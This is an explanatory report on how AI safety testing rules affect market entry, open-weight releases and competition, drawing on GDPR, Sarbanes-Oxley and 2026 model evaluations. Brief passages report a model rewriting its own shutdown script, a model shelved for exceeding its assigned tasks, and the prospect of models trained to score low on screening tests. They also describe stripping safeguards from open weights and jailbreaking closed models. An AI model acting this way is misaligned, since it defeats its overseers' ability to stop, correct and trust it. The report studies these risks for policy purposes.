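*(n + 1)² ≤ S ÷ F*

The count *n* includes the newest firm. The table applies this condition to two markets, one where firms train large models and one where they adapt existing models to a special purpose, such as legal research. A new rule then makes every firm spend $3 million a year on testing, roughly the price of the whole-company audit described earlier. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

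| Market | S | Fixed cost per firm | S ÷ F | Firms | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, without the rule | 1,000 | 36 | 27.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Training, with the rule | 1,000 | 39 | 25.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Adapting, without the rule | 100 | 1 | 100 | 9 | 0 |
| Adapting, with the rule | 100 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 0 |

The four firms that train models become less profitable, but all of them stay. Each of the nine firms that adapt models would lose $3 million a year under the rule, so firms leave until four remain, each earning enough to cover $4 million.

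The difference comes from the size of the testing bill relative to a firm's other fixed costs. Apart from rounding, *n* + 1 is proportional to 1 ÷ √*F*. Testing raises the fixed cost of training by 8%, which lowers *n* + 1 by about 4%. It quadruples the fixed cost of adapting a model, which halves *n* + 1. Because the number of firms must be whole, a small increase in fixed costs can still reduce it by one. If training had cost $38 million instead of $36 million, the same testing requirement would have left room for only three firms.

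With the demand and serving costs from the previous section, the price of the adapted models rises from $7 to $9 per million tokens when competition falls from nine sellers to four, and customers are $8.5 million a year worse off in total. The firms break even before and after, so the rule is worth having only if the tests prevent more than $8.5 million of harm a year.

A cheaper rule would drive out far fewer firms. If each firm had to spend $400,000, close to the first-year cost of the EU's high-risk rules estimated earlier, seven of the nine would remain. More firms can operate when their products differ, but the pattern is the same. If the products were halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's profit formula implies that the $3 million rule would cut the number of firms that adapt models from 17 to seven, while the number that train models would stay at seven.

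### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites hire to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site used. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the average site used 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

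Both measures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year, except in advertising, where ties were still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The recovery doesn't prove the effect was temporary. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so they might have ended the year with more vendors without the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to check this. Regulators also imposed no fines in this industry until late 2020, and website owners may have become less careful about complying once they saw nobody was enforcing the law.

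GDPR did not make vendors pay for anything like a pre-release test, so the study provides little evidence about fixed costs. It is more useful as evidence of how customers respond to regulation. Websites may have kept big vendors because those vendors seemed legally safer, and a bank facing new AI rules might drop a small AI supplier for the same reason, even if the supplier could easily afford the tests.

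App developers are closer to the firms in the entry model, since many are small and an app can cost little to make. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared as GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of their benefit from apps.

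The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply as the total, so the law seems to have kept out some popular apps as well as many that would have had few users. Apps launched after the law also had more users on average. The entry model predicts this, because a firm with higher fixed costs needs more sales to survive. In the example of adapted models, each of the four remaining firms sells twice as much as before.

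Google's own clean-up of its store could also explain why a third of the apps disappeared. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar collapse, although the same law applied there. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it harder to believe that a European law made a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

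Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the drop, but the Oxford researchers say Janßen's team missed this clean-up. The objection is strong enough that the one-third figure probably far overstates the law's effect. A survey in the same study gives better evidence that the law had some effect. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the losses.

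GDPR also reduced what many apps could earn from advertising, which a testing rule would not do. Even a correct estimate of GDPR's effect on apps would therefore overstate the effect of a testing rule with the same compliance costs.

### Audits of small listed companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting law of 2002, is a closer precedent for AI audits. It requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Larger companies must also pay their auditor to check that assessment. Auditors under the White House accord would check an AI company's safety controls in a similar way.

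*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated the cost of the auditor's check by studying companies that outgrew their exemption from it. In a sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies prepared early. The sample does not represent all listed companies, and some companies expected much larger increases. A biotechnology company told GAO that its audit fees would double from $500,000 to $1 million and that its own staff and systems would cost another $400,000.

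Small companies pay less in dollars but more in proportion to their size. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) cites an industry association's figures, which put the cost of Section 404 at about 0.5% of revenue for the average multibillion-dollar company and close to 3% for some small ones. Those figures come from the first years of the law, before regulators simplified the audit standard in 2007.

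Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that their accounts improved, but that on balance compliance lowered the market value of small firms. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay compliance, which let Iliev separate the requirement's effects from those of other changes at the time. The fall in value doesn't necessarily mean that the rule harmed society, because share prices leave out any benefit to people who don't own the shares.

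The Sarbanes-Oxley rules appear to have kept few venture-backed companies off the stock market. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied 21,066 American companies with venture capital funding. About 0.95% of them went public in an average year after 2000, and the researchers estimated that the rate would have been 0.96% without Sarbanes-Oxley. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised the rate to 1.4%, which accounts for only 7.4% of the decline in listings since the 1990s. The Sarbanes-Oxley effect is so small largely because many of the companies that might have gone public were below the exemption threshold.

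The comparison with AI works well for the cost of the audit but less well for its effect on competition. A company that stays off the stock market can still sell its products, whereas a developer that can't afford a compulsory test can't legally release its model.

### What thresholds protect and what they distort

A threshold can remove most of the burden on small developers. If the firms that adapt models in the earlier example were exempt, all nine would stay. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, would require yearly audits only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A $3 million audit would add less than 1% to that spending, and it also adds little to the fixed cost of the firms that train models in the table.

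An exempt developer may still feel pressure to pay for an audit. GAO reviewed studies suggesting that investors trusted companies less when no auditor had checked their controls, and that such companies had to sell their first shares at lower prices. Some exempt companies have their controls checked anyway. An AI start-up with no legal duty to hire an auditor could similarly lose a hospital's business to a competitor that has hired one.

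Exemptions also leave some risky firms unchecked. Exempt firms made up about half of the companies reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, but issued 62% of the corrections to published accounts in 2023. The exemption may not be the cause of this higher share, since exempt firms tend to be smaller and have less developed controls.

#### Staying small on purpose

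A threshold gives a company just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a developer $3 million a year in tests, and a slightly larger model would earn it an extra $2 million. The developer is better off with the smaller model, even if customers would have preferred the larger one.

Gao and colleagues found this behaviour among companies below the $75 million threshold. They compared these companies with somewhat larger ones before and after the SEC first postponed Section 404 for small companies in 2003. The exempt companies invested less in equipment and acquisitions, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. Because the SEC measured a company's size on one day each year, some also released more bad news in the months before that day, which would have lowered their share price when the SEC measured it. The effects were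 weaker among companies further below the threshold.

Other researchers have looked for companies that cluster just below a threshold, which economists call bunching. Ewens and colleagues found bunching at public float thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, but only in the years when each was in force. In their data, companies kept their public float down mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares, and did not change their operations. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found only modest bunching at $75 million, nearly all of it before 2010. So companies respond to thresholds, but the evidence that they give up real growth is mixed.

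An AI developer's incentive to stay below a testing threshold depends on where the threshold is. At 10^26 training operations, the threshold in California and New York, a developer has already invested so much that avoiding a few million dollars of tests would rarely justify training a smaller model. It might worry more about delay or legal liability. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, where training costs far less, a mid-sized company has more reason to stay just below. An AI developer can't shrink for the one day a year when its size is measured, as a listed company can, because its training computation total never falls, but it may be able to argue about which experiments and later training runs count.

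#### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold is based on how much computation a developer used, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years with 1.25 × 10^25. California's rules would not cover that equally capable model, though the EU's strictest ones still would. One built a year later would fall below the EU's threshold too.

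If cheaper chips cut the price of computation by 30% a year, a training run of 10^25 operations that costs €30 million now will cost about €5 million in five years. A threshold fixed at that amount of computation would then cover much smaller companies than intended, while missing models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch.

Lawmakers can reduce both problems by reviewing the threshold often or adding other criteria, as the EU already does. Revenue tests like those in California and the FRONTIER Act protect small companies more directly, but a developer with little revenue can still release a dangerous model. A rule could also require a cheap screening test for every model and expensive tests only for models that score above a set level. That would tie the cost to what the model can do, as long as developers can't train their models to score low on the screening test.

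### When scrutiny of large developers helps newcomers

Safety requirements can also make entry easier if they fall mainly on established companies. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, show this in a mathematical model with one established company and one newcomer. Each company decides what share of its training examples to label for performance and what share for safety. The two goals partly conflict, so more safety labels make the product less useful. The established company has to meet a stricter safety limit because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

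Jagadeesan and colleagues ask how many examples the newcomer needs to perform as well as the incumbent. If the incumbent has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety limit, the answer is proportional to:

*(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)*

Here *L* is how far a product trained only for performance departs from the safest behaviour, and *τ* is how much departure the incumbent is allowed. The exponent *ν* measures how quickly errors shrink as data grows, and Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate of 0.34 for language models. A stricter limit on the incumbent lowers *τ* and makes the bracket larger. With *ν* at 0.34, doubling the bracket cuts the number of examples the newcomer needs by a factor of about 59.

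The newcomer needs only a finite number of examples to compete with an incumbent that has infinitely many. Safety training lowers the incumbent's performance by an amount that more data can't restore, so the newcomer only has to get its own errors below that loss. When the incumbent's data is large but finite, the amount the newcomer needs grows more slowly than the incumbent's dataset. Over a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by only about 5.6. Beyond that range, further growth in the incumbent's data makes no real difference to how much the newcomer needs.

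The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two companies' safety limits converge. Halving the gap between the limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about 15 when the limits are already closer together. A law that set the same standard for everyone would therefore remove the newcomer's advantage and, if it also required expensive tests, add a fixed cost.

This is a reason to apply stricter rules to large developers, but an uncomfortable one, because the newcomer succeeds by selling a less safe product. The result also depends on a conflict between safety and performance. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its assigned tasks, which suggests that some safety faults also make a model less useful. Where safety and performance go together, a newcomer gains little from looser limits. The model behind this result is also much simpler than a real AI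 market. It uses linear regression, a basic statistical method, and leaves out the cost of testing.

### Do large developers back rules to hinder rivals?

Economists have long studied regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Burnat and Davidson cite George Stigler's 1971 work on the subject and a more recent argument that compliance costs can reinforce concentration in AI. Critics charge that large developers ask for safety rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

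A company can have this motive, but only if the rule would remove competitors. In the previous section's example, a testing rule drove out one of four sellers, and each survivor's profit rose by $6 million a month even though the rule had raised its costs. In this section's first example, where firms trained large models, the same rule drove nobody out and cut each firm's profit from $4 million to $1 million a year.

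In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace at the frontier, and OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Critics renewed their accusation, saying both moves were partly meant to entrench the leading companies (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Mills also discusses a bill, introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff in July, that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption so that they could share information about threats. If only the largest companies shared that information, smaller ones would have to find the same threats at their own expense.

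That a company would benefit from a rule is weak evidence of why it supports the rule. Companies can also want regulation because it stops a race that hurts all of them, as in the example of two developers that both cut their testing short. And a mandatory wait is a poor weapon against small rivals. In the earlier estimates, a four-week delay cost a developer of Anthropic's size and one with $100 million in revenue the same share of yearly sales, about 0.4%. A $3 million audit would take 0.004% from the first and 3% from the second. (A start-up that is short of cash might still find the delay harder to survive.)

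The main proposals of 2026 don't fit well with the accusation that large developers want testing rules in order to burden start-ups. A company with that aim would want the rules to cover small developers, but the FRONTIER Act exempts them from its audits, and the White House accord covers only the companies that signed it.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which shows what one large developer asked for in private, does not seem designed to price rivals out of the market. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, which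 would tend to keep evaluations cheap.

They make more sense for a company that wants light rules for itself. Hashim argues that the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, and that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates made the same complaint. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company known for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as replying, in part, that some of its newer ideas were not yet ready to become legislation.

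The draft is therefore better evidence that a large developer tried to limit its own obligations than that it tried to raise its rivals' costs. Limiting its own obligations would also be a form of capture, but the harm would fall on the public, which would be less protected. Small developers would probably find the weaker rules easier to meet.

Small companies can influence regulation too. After they complained about Section 404, the SEC postponed the auditor's check for them several times, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Congress extended the exemption to many newly listed companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it again in 2020. Under a May 2026 SEC proposal, only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row would have to pay for the check (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that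 this would newly exempt 26.7% of the companies that report to it (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*).

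## Do the costs fall differently on open and closed models?

Testing an open-weight model costs its developer more before release and less afterwards. Users can retrain downloaded copies and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so the developer has to find out beforehand how dangerous the model could become. The developer of a closed model can rely more on safeguards that it controls, but it has to keep testing and running them as long as it sells the model. Outsiders test open-weight models at their own expense, though mostly after release. Open-weight developers also find it harder to recover what they spend, because other companies can sell access to the same model and push its price down.

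| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer need to test? | The model and the service around it, including filters | The model alone, also with its safeguards removed and after hostile retraining |
| Who else can test it? | People the developer admits, and customers within its terms of use | Anyone with enough computing power |
| What can the developer fix after release? | The model, the filters and individual users' access | Only later versions and its own service |
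| Who monitors use? | The developer or its licensed partners | Whoever runs each copy, if anyone |
| How does the developer recover the cost? | Through its profit on each token | Through its own hosting, custom work, other products or investors' money |

The developer of a closed model can face higher continuing costs than the developer of an open-weight one. In the earlier example of a single seller, a filter added $1 to the cost of serving a million tokens. At the new price of $15.50, the seller would still sell 9.5 trillion tokens a month, so the filter would cost it $9.5 million a month. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't pay for filters on copies that other people run. Those users have to run their own filters or go without. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and red-teaming among the jobs an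 organisation takes on when it runs its own copy.

### Why open weights need a harder test

Many people remove safeguards from open-weight models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered versions of advanced models with every guardrail deliberately removed. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025.

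Filters outside the model aren't included when a developer releases the weights, so a test of the developer's online service can be misleading about the released model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with filters on. Testing only the filtered service would have understated the unfiltered rate by more than two-thirds.

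A developer therefore has to work out how much the model could help a capable attacker who has the weights. To find out, the developer can retrain a copy to stop refusing, or go further and retrain a copy to be as good as possible at the dangerous task. Both take computing power and specialists, and the developer must keep the retrained copies secure.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested, before releasing gpt-oss, how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused requests, then trained others to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They compared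 these with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy demands stronger safeguards. Retraining raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing, but barely changed the hacking scores. In biology, the retrained model generally scored highest among open-weight models, though usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models but would not substantially advance those models' capabilities. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach "High" in biology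 or hacking.

The comparison with other open models was probably unfavourable to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain them in the same way. The worst-case estimate could still be too low. OpenAI had fairly little training data for the dangerous tasks and used simple software tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have made the model perform better on those tasks.

OpenAI did not publish the cost of the study. If a developer spent as much on computing as the attacker it had in mind, the bill would start at $1 million, or 125 times the $8,000 estimated earlier for a hacking test with eight repeats. The cost could be much lower if the model stopped improving early in the retraining, and would be higher if the developer retrained rival models too.

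### Similar tests in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American developer, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 after a comparable but apparently less demanding test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company retrained Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for biological, chemical and hacking risks. It doesn't mention training a version to excel at tasks in those areas. The omission may matter less than it seems in biology, because OpenAI found that most of the gain there came from ending refusals and from web browsing.

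Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for example, checked whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research checked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Both companies relied heavily on comparing their models with ones that anyone could already download. This makes sense for a single release, because an attacker who can't get one model can use another. But the comparison gets easier to pass as the available models improve. If each of ten releases is only 3% more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the tenth model will be 34% more capable than the one that preceded the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

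Chinese developers also began to treat releasing weights as a separate decision. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

DeepSeek went further on paper. On 3 December it published a policy under which a model approved for its online service needs a second approval before DeepSeek releases the weights. An article from the Chinese news site Guancha, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), sets out the details. DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without its service's guardrails, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would then put the model in one of three tiers for each area:

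- L1, weaker than the best existing open-weight model: DeepSeek can release the weights after routine tests.
- L2, at least as strong as the best open-weight model but behind the frontier: it must first analyse how close the model comes to certain "red lines".
- L3, level with the frontier or ahead of it: it can release the weights only if that analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety.

Under a policy like this, the developer that releases the most capable open model pays for the hard analysis, and a developer just behind it pays only for routine tests. That keeps costs down for small developers, but it rewards companies for coming second. It is unclear whether DeepSeek will follow the policy. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website.

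### Tests that outsiders pay for

An outside tester can download an open-weight model and start work without asking anyone. In the earlier example, a tester with a capped connection to a closed model needed five and a half days to run 8 billion tokens. With downloaded weights, the tester could rent four times as many processors and finish in about a day and a half at roughly the same cost.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has tested several Chinese open-weight models in this way. Its remit includes evaluating the AI of foreign adversaries, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (the centre's new name).

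| Published | Model and developer | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | About eight months behind the American frontier; DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (joint test with the UK's AISI) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models |

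CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how much of the cost of testing an open model can shift to the public. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, safeguards or whether outsiders could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. CAISI downloaded the weights and tested all three on its own cloud servers. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when asked to build working attacks as an agent. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though it resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

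Other testers can check such results. UK AISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, at least on narrow tasks. But CAISI measured the full abilities of closed American models using versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which only the developers can supply.

Free outside testing is a limited saving because it usually comes too late to influence the release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, appeared 22 days after the weights did. CAISI also left each model's built-in safeguards in place, so it did not run the worst-case test that open weights most need. An outsider could run that test, but would need the same specialists and computing budget as the developer.

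The timing was unusual for Kimi K3. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their assessment between those dates. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Without the weights, they depended on the developer's service, as they would with a closed model.

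### Who pays when the weights are free?

Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to the model. The company pays for processors and electricity but not for training or testing, so it can charge close to marginal cost, and the developer has to match that price.

In the market used earlier for pass-through, a single seller charges $15 per million tokens and earns $100 million a month before fixed costs. If the developer releases the weights and eight other companies host the model at the same cost, the price falls to $7 and each of the nine hosts, including the developer, earns $4 million a month. A $3 million audit would take 3% of the developer's monthly earnings if the model is closed and 75% if it is open.

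Society gains overall from the release in this example, leaving aside any misuse. Customers are $112 million a month better off and the other hosts earn $32 million, while the developer loses $96 million. Most of the benefit goes to people who don't have to pay for the tests.

Actual prices are consistent with thin margins but don't prove them, because cheaper models may simply cost less to run. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate of as little as a quarter. The gap is less clear when the comparison is with a small closed model. The table shows the developers' prices per million tokens, which CAISI used in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026.

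| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GPT-5.4 mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| New text the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text it has already read | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

For tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

A developer can keep more of the market by selling access to a model before releasing its weights. In the example, a developer that was the only host for 11 days, the gap Moonshot planned for Kimi K3, would earn about $37 million. As one of nine hosts, it would need nine months to earn that much. This assumes that customers arrive at once, which they rarely do. But delaying the weights for testing costs a developer little if it can sell access in the meantime, and may even make it money.

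Very large models may also attract fewer hosts, because they need more hardware. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. With three hosts instead of nine, each would earn $25 million a month in the example.

#### Other reasons to release weights

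Companies that give weights away usually hope to earn money from something else. Alibaba charges for hosting and running its open Qwen models. Thinking Machines offers Inkling on Tinker, its paid service for customising models (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). OpenAI sells closed flagship models alongside gpt-oss. Investors can also cover the costs for years. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but the stock market valued it at $65 billion in July 2026.

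*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the decision with a mathematical model in which a developer sets a fee and chooses how much to disclose, and another company builds a product on its AI model. Later, a rival model appears. Disclosure makes the product cheaper to build, which increases use now, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. The experience the company gains by using the first model discourages switching, because only part of it carries over to another.

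If the customer's experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can. If experience matters more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer discloses less. If experience matters a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and discloses more again, because a customer with that much experience is unlikely to leave. In this last case, a law requiring full disclosure could backfire. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its fee at once, and the customer might invest less in the product.

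The model treats AI quality as fixed and leaves out testing costs, but it suggests that openness depends on commercial strategy and can change with it. Meta gave away its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

### The EU's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open models from part of the paperwork. According to the European Commission, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

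The exemption saves developers little money. The Future Society estimates that technical documentation costs only about €30,000, excluding the quality system. A developer could also lose the exemption by trying to recover its costs through the licence. If it lets anyone download the weights but charges large hosts a fee, the licence is probably no longer free and open-source.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. An open-weight developer of such a model has the same duties as a closed one. Meeting them costs an estimated €1 million or so per model, and a worst-case test could double that.

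A company that modifies someone else's model can count as a developer under the law. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the original training cost €30 million, a company would have to spend about €10 million on retraining to exceed that threshold. Even then, its documentation duties cover only what it changed. A software company that spends €50,000 adapting a model for law firms stays far below the threshold, although the separate rules for high-risk uses may still apply to its product.

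This threshold protects the many small companies that adapt open models. The paper by Xu and colleagues cites a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen alone, and few of their makers could afford a full set of tests. But removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation. Even the attacker in OpenAI's study, with a budget in the low millions of dollars, would stay below the threshold. The original developer therefore bears almost the whole burden of testing for such changes.

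### Do open developers publish less about their tests?

How much a developer publishes about its testing seems to depend more on the company than on whether it releases weights. OpenAI described its worst-case study of gpt-oss in a full research paper, and Thinking Machines named its four outside testers and summarised what they found. Z.ai reported scores for general ability but none for safeguards. Among closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI publish long system cards, but others have disclosed little about how long outsiders had to test their models.

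Closed models don't always have strong safeguards, and FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke two of them. With an open-weight model, customers can at least check the developer's claims themselves, as CAISI did when it found DeepSeek's model further behind than the company's results suggested.

Audits are not yet a clear selling point for closed models, and many buyers evidently care more about price and control. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

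Government purchasing may be the first thing to change this. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the US government's purchasing agency evaluate AI during procurement. FAR.AI proposes that governments make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of purchase. Closed developers would find such a condition easier to meet, because they control the whole service. With an open-weight model, the hosting company would have to supply and test the filters.

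### Do testing rules put open models at a disadvantage?

Supporters of open models can make a strong economic case against uniform testing rules. An open-weight developer needs more expensive testing and earns less from each user. It also can't report misuse it never sees or withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, so it can't fulfil some duties written for online services. If these rules led companies to stop releasing weights, customers would lose the lower prices of open models. Chatham House similarly says that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

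The reply is that the harder test reflects a real difference in risk. The developer of a closed model can add a filter the day after it discovers a danger it missed, but the public has to live with an open developer's mistake. The cost is also modest for the companies that would have to pay it. Together, a worst-case test and an audit would cost $4 million, which is about 4% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue and 0.03% of the money DeepSeek was raising. Based on the entry model in the previous section, $4 million would probably be prohibitive for small developers and universities, but most current rules exempt them.

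If people can already download an equally capable model from a developer that ignores the rule, an expensive test protects hardly anyone and only burdens the company that obeys. Claims about the danger also need checking. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would speed up attacks. OpenAI competes with those models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts his warning with a July test in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. That result covers one open model at one time, and open models have been catching up with closed ones within months.

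A rule could therefore follow DeepSeek's tiers and require the expensive test only for models that would be more dangerous than any already available, with a fixed upper limit so that small increases in danger don't add up. A government could also pay for the test, since most of the gains from open weights go to the public. At $1 million to $2 million each, several tests would fit within the UK AI Security Institute's budget of £66 million a year. The developer would have to hand over the weights before publishing them. During the 11 days planned for Kimi K3, the institutes had access only to Moonshot's online service.

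## How do testing costs affect the use of AI in health care, finance and government?

A hospital, bank or government agency usually can't rely on the tests a developer ran before release, because those tests don't show how well the model does a particular job on its own patients, customers or records. Somebody has to test the model again for that use, and much of the cost falls on the organisation that uses it. Most of this cost is fixed, so it is hardest on small organisations that work alone. Among American hospitals, belonging to a larger group seems to matter more than a hospital's own size. Approval also has commercial value, because some of these customers can't legally buy a product without it.

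### Why a tested model needs another test

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, offers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, notes that the model scored an AUROC of 0.63 in an outside test, far below the advertised figure. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The paper attributes most such failures to differences between the patients in the original test and those at the new hospital.

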